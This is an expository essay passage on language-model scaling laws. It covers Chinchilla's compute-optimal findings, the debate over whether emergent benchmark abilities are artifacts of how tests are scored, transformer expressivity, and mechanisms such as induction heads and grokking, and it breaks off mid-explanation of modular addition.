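Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters, did better on a wide range of tests. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a model would have about 5.5 times the parameters but train on only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. They attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, however short, which made training on less data look worse than it was.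 Many of their models were also very small.

Later work has revised the numbers again. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and found that the published constants fit it badly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to another collection of web text, with α and β set equal, and obtained an E of about 1.87. The exponents also affect the best number of tokens per parameter, which grows with compute C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). This number stays at roughly Chinchilla's 20 if the exponents are equal, but would nearly double with every thousandfold increase in compute if α is 0.34 and β is 0.28.

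The most important weakness of the limit claim is its reliance on extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes Hoffmann and colleagues' own runs well when fitted to all of them. When it was fitted only to the runs that used less compute, its predictions for those that used more got worse as the gap in compute grew. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, which seems right. A good fit over a few orders of magnitude is a reason to expect the next one to look similar, but a much weaker reason to trust the value of E.

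### The drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3

Branwen compared losses in different units when he wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what another large reduction would bring. The 3.3 is in bits, because he read GPT-2's perplexity off a chart as about 10, and log₂(10) is 3.32. His formula for the 1.73, 2.57 × C^(−0.048), gives nats. Henighan and colleagues list the same law in nats per token as (C / (3.47 × 10⁸))^(−0.048), which is equivalent since (3.47 × 10⁸)^0.048 is 2.57.

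In nats, GPT-2's loss is ln(10), or 2.30. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for parameters also gives 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size. The loss therefore fell by about a quarter. Even this is approximate, because each model predicted held-out text from its own training mixture. On two tests that both models took, the published perplexities in Radford and colleagues and Brown and colleagues give the following losses:

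| Text | GPT-2 (nats) | GPT-3 (nats) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own held-out text | 2.30 | 1.73 | 25% |
| Penn Treebank (news articles), per word | 3.58 | 3.02 | 16% |
| LAMBADA, last word of each passage | 2.16 | 1.10 | 49% |

The loss halved on LAMBADA, where the missing word depends on a whole paragraph. Loss on words that need distant context fell far more than the average loss, as Branwen's account would predict. GPT-3 also had different data and a longer context window, so the improvement may not be due to size alone.

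Correcting the units strengthens his argument. By his figures, a thousand times more compute would bring a much smaller reduction than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did. In consistent units, the reduction would be 28%, slightly more than in that step.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical version of Wei's point that a smooth average can hide uneven gains. They suppose that prediction depends on many separate skills and facts, called quanta, and that a model has either learned a quantum or hasn't. It learns the most frequently useful ones first. The frequencies follow a power law, with the k-th quantum helping on a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)). If every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount whenever it applies, the loss after learning the first n is a constant plus a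 power-law term proportional to n^(−α).

In a small example with invented numbers, α is 1, the most useful skill applies once in 100 tokens, each skill saves 2 bits whenever it applies, and a model needs 1,000 examples to learn each one.

| Rank of skill | Applies once in | Training tokens needed | Saving per token (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 tokens | 100,000 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 400 tokens | 400,000 | 0.005 |
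| 10 | 10,000 tokens | 10 million | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 100 million tokens | 100 billion | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100,000 | 1 trillion tokens | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

With 10 million tokens the model learns ten skills, with a billion it learns a hundred, and with 100 billion it learns a thousand. The loss that remains from unlearned skills is about 0.02/n bits per token, where n is the number of skills learned, so it falls tenfold with each hundredfold increase in text, as a scaling law would predict. If a logical skill ranks 1,000th, the model needs about 100 billion tokens to learn it. If it ranks 100,000th, the model would need over 3,000 times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on, and would never learn the skill if the text ran out first. The loss curve would not show whether the model had learned it, because the skill would lower the loss by only about two trillionths of a bit per token, which is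 far too small to measure.

When a model learns logic therefore depends on how often logic improves its predictions. A general rule of inference applies to whales, contracts and computer programs alike, so it might be useful far more often than any single fact, and a model might learn it early. But a model could also learn hundreds of narrower patterns that each cover one kind of text. The general rule would then reduce loss only in the cases those patterns miss, which could be very rare. The quantization model is compatible with both possibilities. It also suggests that adding text full of reasoning could move logic up the ranking, so that a model improves at logic without any increase in scale.

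Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while their average loss fell smoothly.

Real language models fit the hypothesis less neatly. The researchers examined Pythia, a family of openly available models of different sizes, and found that the loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at a particular size. On most tokens, the loss improved at several sizes. The researchers suggest this is because most tokens depend on several quanta at once, which is possible but makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Frequency is also only a guess about the order in which models learn, and researchers can measure that order directly.

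### Scaling laws from the statistics of language

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) also offers an explanation of the scaling laws, one that doesn't involve skills. It starts from how far back in a text a model can usefully look. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls in proportion to n^(−β). A model trained on P tokens can't detect correlations much weaker than 1/√P, because chance patterns in the data are about that strong. Setting n^(−β) equal to 1/√P gives the furthest useful distance, which grows as P^(1/(2β)).

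The second factor is how much a longer context helps. When an ideal predictor sees only the last n tokens, its loss exceeds the minimum it approaches as n grows by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). Setting n to the furthest useful distance gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)). The researchers measured γ and β separately and didn't tune the exponent to fit the loss curves they wanted to predict.

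For a collection of simple stories, γ was 0.34 and β was 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.19. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.14. Both exponents matched the curves of models that the researchers trained from scratch. On the stories, a hundred times as much data should let a model use text from about 14 times as far back and remove nearly 60% of the excess loss.

This is a more impressive test than fitting a curve afterwards, though it covers only a few tens of tokens of useful context, or a few sentences. The result also weakens the step from the loss claim to the limit claim. If loss falls in a regular way because models learn correlations over longer distances, that regularity is not evidence that they are approaching logic. It doesn't confirm the quantization model either. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that other researchers have obtained power laws from artificial data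 in which the frequencies follow no power law.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Even with unlimited training text, a transformer might be unable to do the reasoning that a prediction requires. It predicts each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions at the same time. A longer problem adds more to process in each layer but doesn't add layers. Scaling up doesn't necessarily add many layers either. GPT-3 had far more parameters than GPT-2 but only twice as many layers, 96 instead of 48.

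William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that everything a transformer can compute in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰, assuming the numbers inside it have limited precision. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve with gates that count their inputs.

Suppose five people sit in a row and repeatedly swap seats, and a model must work out who sits where at the end. Following a thousand swaps one by one takes a thousand steps. It is faster to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps. If fixed-depth circuits are weaker than circuits whose depth grows in this way, as most complexity theorists believe, every transformer will fail on some sufficiently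 long list of swaps. The same applies to working out whether a deeply nested formula of "and", "or" and "not" is true.

In practice, a hundred layers might be enough for any list of swaps that fits in the model's context window. But nobody knows a comparable shortcut for deciding whether a conclusion follows from a long list of facts and if–then rules, where each deduction may depend on the one before.

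A chain of thought removes much of this limit. In the seating problem, the model can write down the new order after every swap. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the benefit depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the problem. If the steps grow only with the logarithm of the length, the chain adds little. If they grow in proportion to the length, a slightly modified transformer can follow any process with a fixed set of states, such as the seating orders. If they grow as a power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can in polynomial time. These include the if–then problem and checking a formal proof. They may not include all of logic, since nobody has found a polynomial-time way to decide whether an arbitrary formula of "and", "or" and "not" is true in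 every case.

During pretraining, a model has to predict each token in one pass, without writing notes, which complicates the idea that ideal prediction would teach it logic. If a textbook gives an answer without the working, the model may be unable to compute that answer in that pass and have to guess from surface clues, but it can compute each step when the working is shown. Pretraining could therefore teach a model the individual steps of an argument. For long arguments, the model would also need to write the steps out when someone uses it, which favours broad scaling over narrow scaling.

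A text predictor could therefore learn logic in principle. Logic would lower its loss, and a transformer that writes out its reasoning can apply general rules to problems of any length. But Merrill and Sabharwal prove only that suitable parameters exist. No known theorem guarantees that training on ordinary text will find them, or find them before the text runs out. The loss curve could look almost the same whether or not the model learns logic, so researchers have to test for logical abilities directly.

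## Sudden jumps on benchmarks and how they are measured

The usual way to test an ability directly is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Loss falls smoothly as the models in a family get larger, but benchmark scores often follow a different pattern. A score may stay near zero across several sizes and then rise sharply. An optimist might take these jumps as grounds for hope that general reasoning will also appear without warning at some larger size, while a sceptic might reply that the jumps come from how people score the tests.

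### GPT-3's arithmetic

GPT-3's developers gave all eight of their models ten arithmetic tests, each with 2,000 random problems. They put 50 solved examples before each problem and accepted an answer only if every digit was right.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
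| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 29.2% |

Accuracy on three-digit addition stayed below 1% while the models grew 54-fold, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. It reached 80% after a further 26-fold increase in size.

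The model size at which accuracy on two-digit addition jumps depends on how many solved examples the prompt includes. The 13-billion-parameter model got 15% of the additions right with no examples, 73% with one, and 56% with fifty.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a chart, the score stays at the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it, so extending the smaller models' curve would not have predicted the rise. Their examples include the following, with the smallest scale at which each ability appeared. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models.

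| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written-out steps in eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from a chain of thought on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
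| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The scales in the table are only rough. The table lists three-digit arithmetic as appearing at 13 billion parameters, but the GPT-3 model of that size got only 8% of three-digit addition problems right.

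Results on the Word in Context benchmark are good evidence for the scaling hypothesis. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the problem. But PaLM, which has the same general design, beat chance once Google scaled it to about eight times GPT-3's compute. Branwen's strong version of the hypothesis would predict that more scale would be enough, even though experts had suspected a missing idea.

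Other cases support the scaling hypothesis less clearly. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not. Both were larger than the PaLM model and were trained with more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's better training data may be one reason, and they don't treat any particular scale as necessary for an ability.

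"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" asked whether further scaling would bring further abilities, but did not claim that it would. It said that some abilities might never emerge, for example on tasks far from anything in the training data, and that others might level off before they became useful. It also suggested that strict scoring could hide gradual progress. On six tasks where LaMDA's smaller models scored near chance, the loss on the correct answers was already improving.

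### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this suspicion into a general explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They assume that a model with N parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α on each token of the answer, where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss falls smoothly as N grows. The probability of getting one token right is p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and the errors are independent, the probability of getting all of them right is p^L.

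Suppose the answer has ten tokens and three models of increasing size differ in how often they get a token right:

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first two models, accuracy per token less than doubles, but the share of fully correct answers rises more than 300-fold. On a chart, the smallest model would seem unable to do the task at all, and it would probably score exactly zero on a test of 100 questions.

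To test the explanation, the researchers had the four GPT-3 family models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, the familiar jump appeared. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts.

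The table of GPT-3's arithmetic scores shows a hint of this. On three-digit addition, 0.15% of 2,000 problems is three correct answers, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model's 0.9% is eighteen. Accuracy rose sixfold along the part of the curve that looks flat, though with such small numbers some of the rise could be luck.

The same table suggests that compounding does not fully explain the jump. If each sum had three digits and the errors were independent, the cube root of accuracy would give the accuracy per digit. This is 11% for the smallest model, 21% at 6.7 billion parameters, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. The rise is much gentler than in the original scores, but it still steepens after 6.7 billion. Schaeffer and colleagues had no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so their smooth curves can't show whether accuracy bends upward in that range.

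Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the answer is often a single letter. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the jump in these scores comes from a threshold. Suppose a model gives the best wrong option a probability of 0.30. If its probability for the right option grows from 0.28 to 0.32, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. If many questions are about equally hard, their scores all change at around the same model size. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which the benchmark measures the probability that a hidden score Z exceeds a threshold τ. This probability can change sharply even though the distribution of Z changes smoothly.

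Next, the researchers surveyed published results on BIG-Bench. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed a possible emergent ability. In a hand-compiled list of these abilities, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases: multiple-choice grade, which gives a point when the right option has the highest probability, and exact string match, which gives a point only for a perfect answer. This figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tests that use these two metrics, because common metrics would dominate such a list anyway. A direct comparison is more convincing. On tasks where LaMDA's score jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

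Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, and found that the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead scored the networks by counting only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score rose sharply at a particular size for some cutoffs. They got a similar jump from transformers that classified handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a model classified every character in a set correctly.

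Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper makes a more cautious claim, that some reported emergent abilities seem to be products of the analysis. It doesn't rule out that language models can have such abilities.

### Replies to the metric argument

One reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and Lean would have rejected the proof of the Riemann hypothesis if a single step had been invalid. For these purposes, the rise from 0.1% to 90% in the ten-token example is a real change in what a model is good for. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want. But if their account is right, anyone tracking the accuracy per token could have predicted the change.

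Partial credit can also be misleading. The product of 47 and 83 is 3,901. A model could guess that the answer begins with 3 because 40 × 80 is 3,200, and that it ends with 1 because 7 × 3 is 21. If it fills in the middle at random, it gets at least two of the four digits right without being able to multiply. Edit distance might therefore improve smoothly because the model is learning more of these shortcuts, while it learns to multiply later and more suddenly.

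The same problem affects the Brier score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a better Brier score does not always mean that a model has improved at the task. A model that knows nothing and puts all its confidence in one of four options scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, or 1.5 on average. If it instead gives each option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, although it still knows nothing. Wei and colleagues found something similar on three multiple-choice tasks. As LaMDA grew, it gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers, and these probabilities separated only at a certain scale, when accuracy rose. So the loss on the right answer can fall long before the model can distinguish it from the wrong ones.

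Some jumps also seem to remain when the metric changes. Three of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined still showed jumps under metrics that give partial credit for written answers. This is weak evidence, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, are very sensitive to small changes in error rate. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the metric explanation fails on other tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation.

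The survey also criticizes the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used for BIG-Bench. This score is the range of a model family's results divided by the square root of the median squared change from one model size to the next. If four models, from smallest to largest, score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 and the divisor is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. That is below the researchers' threshold, although most people would call the last change a jump. Their count of metrics that show emergence may therefore be too low.

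### Thresholds in loss

Size may be the wrong quantity to plot, because loss also depends on the amount of training text. Du and colleagues trained over 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared their losses with their scores on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss had almost the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, such as reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

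The same threshold appeared on the exam questions in a continuous measure, the probability that models assigned to the correct option. However, the evidence for the threshold comes from only three models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The other 28 were trained on at most 500 billion tokens and stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to this mixture of text and this way of dividing it into tokens.

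Later work supports the general idea. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that, on an artificial task, small models of different sizes acquired one form of recall at a loss of about 0.065 and another at a little over 0.1. The larger models reached these losses after fewer training examples. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with equal loss have equal ability, even if their architectures and tokenizers differ, as long as they were pretrained on the same data.

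These results support the claim about abilities, because they tie abilities to loss itself. They also give size a smaller role, since a model can reach a lower loss in other ways. But they concern base models, and o3 gained far more than its loss would suggest once OpenAI had trained it to reason. They also don't make new abilities predictable. A developer who knows that exam scores rise once loss falls to 2.2 still doesn't know which new abilities, if any, will appear at 1.5. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and they conclude that well-chosen metrics reduce this irregularity but don't remove it.

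### Differences between models of the same size

Most scaling charts show one model at each size, because training many large models would cost too much. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers. The 200 models at each size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training data. They were trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested on numbers with 40.

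At many sizes, some models mostly failed on the longer numbers and the others mostly succeeded. A chart with one model per size can therefore show a jump because it happens to include a failure at one size and a success at the next. On a simpler counting task, some seeds gave a sudden jump and others a nearly straight line. Over all 200 addition runs, the share of successes mostly rose gradually with model size. The first successes appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, but most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes.

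The models still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. This is a problem for the simplest version of the metric argument, because individual models differ sharply even on a continuous measure. The result also weakens the idea that an ability switches on at a fixed size, since size mainly changes a model's chance of success.

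Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. Training these from scratch many times was impractical, so they reset some of the final parts at random and continued training on a mixture of news text and 10% MMLU exam questions. Of 80 models with 0.5 billion parameters, some scored near 0% on MMLU and the rest scored 25% or more. All 80 models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or above. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and a score near 0% means that a model did not answer in the required format. The gap between the groups therefore mostly reflects whether a model answered with a valid letter, and only partly whether it knew the subject.

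Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a sequence of digits that had started to repeat. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the ability appeared suddenly, at a different point in training for each seed.

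Careless tuning of small models may exaggerate jumps further. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of settings such as the learning rate and found that 8% of them came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, against 28% at 134 million. A small model with hastily chosen settings is therefore more likely to fall short of what its size allows, which makes the next size look like a bigger step than it is. (Their measurements are of loss, so the effect on benchmark scores is a plausible guess.)

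### Jumps and abstraction

The dispute over emergence is about how suddenly abilities appear and whether anyone can predict them. Whether a model has learned an abstraction is a separate question, because sudden jumps and abstraction can each occur without the other. The autoencoders' scores jumped because of a cutoff the researchers had picked, and the networks had learned no new principle at that size. In the addition experiment, average accuracy rose fairly gradually with size, even though each successful model had learned a method that worked on longer numbers than any it had seen.

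Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows the difference clearly. They trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions. A model can turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" by using the grammatical rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, or a surface rule, which moves the first auxiliary. All the question examples in training fit both rules. The test used sentences like "The dog that has barked is asleep", where the grammatical rule moves "is" and the surface rule wrongly moves "has". A model that always follows the grammatical rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the surface rule scores 0%.

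Models with three layers scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most models scored 100% and some scored 0%, depending on the random seed. If seven in ten had scored 100% and the others 0%, the average would have been 70%, and a chart of averages would have shown no progress between three and six layers, even though most of the larger models had learned the correct rule and none of the smaller ones had. The models that scored 0% had the same size and training text as those that scored 100%, so scale made models more likely to learn a general rule but did not guarantee that they would learn the right one.

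GPT-3's addition scores leave the same question open. Its developers searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test and found only 17. They also noticed that the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating, not just recalling sums. But if it had used the same method for every column, with a constant error rate, 80% accuracy on three-digit numbers would imply about 75% on four-digit and 70% on five-digit numbers. The actual figures were about 25% and 10%. GPT-3 processes numbers in irregular chunks of several digits, which may explain some of the shortfall. Still, it had not yet learned a procedure that works for numbers of any length, and the jump from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition could not have shown this.

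Other researchers explain many of the jumps without assuming that models gained new reasoning abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposed emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. GPT-3's results partly fit this explanation. A single example raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on two-digit addition from 15% to 73%. One example can hardly teach a model to add, so it probably showed the model how to use an ability it already had.

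BIG-Bench also contains tests of logic, and in 2022 the results were mixed. Wei and colleagues classified 67 of its tasks as emergent, including logical deduction, which emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and logic grid puzzles, which emerged with PaLM. No model beat chance on formal fallacies, mathematical induction or tracking shuffled objects. Tasks labelled as logical reasoning were not especially likely to be emergent. These results are weak evidence for or against the limit claim. Flat scores can rise with a larger model, as Google's did on Word in Context, and a model can improve on logical deduction either by following the premises or by getting better at guessing which conclusions sound plausible.

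## How abilities form during training

To find out how a model acquired an ability, researchers study checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save at intervals during training. They can test each copy or trace the internal computations that produce its answers.

### From word frequencies to longer contexts

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a model with 124 million parameters and GPT-2's design five times. All five runs used the same 5.1 billion tokens of web text, but with different starting parameters and the text in a different order. Each run went through the text about six and a half times. Here is how one model continued the words "This is" at different points:

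| Training step | Tokens read | Continuation of "This is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "469 gush liqueur Defense trophies Jakarta Sale …" |
| 100 | 3.3 million | A row of commas |
| 1,000 | 33 million | "a few of the first of the same of the world's …" |
| 10,000 | 330 million | "a great way to make a difference in your life." |
| 100,000 | 3.3 billion | "a very important part of the process of getting your business off …" |
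| 1 million | 33 billion | "a great opportunity to own a beautiful home in the desirable area …" |

After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the models' output consisted of "the", commas and full stops. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their continuations contained the phrase "of the first". By the end of training, the models could write several coherent sentences in a row.

The researchers also compared the models' predictions with those of n-gram models built from the same text. The predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at around step 1,000, then to two-word statistics, and then to three-, four- and five-word statistics in turn. Token frequency explained 76% of the variation in when the models learned to predict each token. This fits the idea that models learn the most frequently useful things first, although the frequency of a skill is much harder to measure than that of a token.

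Average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and these changes happened at similar points in all five runs. Since the text was in a different order in each run, a particular batch of text can't have caused them. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested whether the order holds more widely. The researchers examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, from two training collections. The models included transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, though these two only at about 130 to 170 million parameters. They measured the probabilities each checkpoint gave to words in over 110,000 sentences outside the training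 data, then checked how well three simple quantities predicted these probabilities: the word's frequency, its five-word statistics, and how similar its meaning was to that of the words before it.

All the models went through the same phases. First, the influence of word frequency and similarity of meaning rose. Then frequency mattered less and five-word statistics mattered more, and finally the balance settled. The three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions at the peak of the first phase, and less later, but still at least half. Even a perfect predictor would tend to agree with five-word statistics, because these describe the text it has to predict, so this result doesn't mean that half of what a trained model does is n-gram counting.

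The results support the lower levels of Branwen's account, in which a model learns frequencies, then associations, then word order. They provide little evidence about the upper levels, because neither study used sequences longer than five words or tested reasoning. In Michaelov and colleagues' study, the three quantities lost the most explanatory power in the largest models late in training, when these models already scored higher than the smaller ones on benchmarks. So the largest models were probably learning something more complex by then, which could have been facts, longer phrases or reasoning. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on a different kind of language model, which learned grammar early, and world knowledge and reasoning later and less reliably.

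The order within one training run also differs from the order across model sizes, so the history from GPT-1 to GPT-3 is not a slow version of the table above. Chang and colleagues' model was about the size of GPT-1 and wrote coherent sentences after 1% of its training. Small models also went through all of Michaelov and colleagues' phases. Larger models had moved further from simple word frequencies by the end of training, but size had no consistent effect on when models reached each phase. In the Pythia family, larger models generally reached the phases earlier, but of two GPT-2 sizes, the larger one reached them later.

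The two orders are still somewhat connected. Models of different sizes tend to behave alike at the same loss, so a small model's training may preview the early part of a large model's, as Chang and colleagues suggest. It can't show what the large model learns once its loss falls below the lowest the small model can reach, which is when, according to the scaling hypothesis, logic should appear.

### Heads that continue repeated patterns

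The n-gram studies describe a model's predictions without examining how the model computes them. In a few cases, researchers have also found the mechanism behind a new ability and watched it form.

A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each of which selects earlier tokens and copies information from them to the current position. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that continue repeated patterns. Their example is the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the model reads the name "Dursleys" as several tokens, ending in "urs" and "leys". The pair works as follows:

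1. When the model reads the name for the first time, a head in an early layer attaches a note to "leys" that the token before it was "urs".
2. Later in the text, the model reads "urs" again.
3. A head in a later layer, the induction head, searches for a token whose note says "urs". It finds "leys" and raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

The same steps work for any two tokens, even in a random sequence the model has never seen. An induction head is therefore an abstraction, a rule that applies to cases unlike those in training.

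Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model learns from preceding text by comparing its loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to roughly 0.4 nats, so the model gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. The change produced a visible bump in the otherwise smooth overall loss curve.

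The timing alone doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement, so the researchers also compared and altered models. One-layer models never improved in this way, which is expected if the mechanism needs two heads in different layers. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could carry out the mechanism alone, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier than before. When they removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the improvement disappeared. The evidence is weaker for large models because the researchers didn't remove heads from them and had only about 15 checkpoints per model, so another mechanism could have formed in the same window.

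Later work on small transformers supports the causal account. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a sudden drop in loss just as induction heads form. After training, cutting the first layer's heads off from the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01%, to 99.98%, so the second layer's heads were producing the answers. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified model the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would make it take about four times as long. At least in this simple setting, the timing of a sudden ability can be predicted.

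Induction heads are weak evidence for the limit claim for two reasons. First, the improvement was about the same in models of many sizes, so once a model had a second layer, further scaling added little by this measure. However, a fixed gain is harder to achieve when the starting loss is lower, so larger models may still have learned more. Second, induction heads predict that whatever followed a token before will follow it again, which is a general rule but not a logical one. In the *Harry Potter* passage, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and the models became worse at predicting "Potter" after the induction heads formed.

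### A network that switches from memory to a rule

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows a very small network making the change Branwen had expected, from memorising sums to using a general method, and identifies the method it learned.

The task was modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. The researchers' clock had 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 is 126 − 113, or 13. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size or order.

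The trained network adds 55 and 71 in four steps:

1. **It places both numbers on a circle.** On one of its circles, each number lies 14/113 of a turn beyond the previous one. After dropping full turns, 55 is at 92/113 of a turn and 71 is at 90/113.
2. **It adds the two angles.** The result is 182/113, or one full turn and 69/113. Full turns make no difference on a circle, so the network never has to subtract 113. It represents angles by their sines and cosines, and combines them with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
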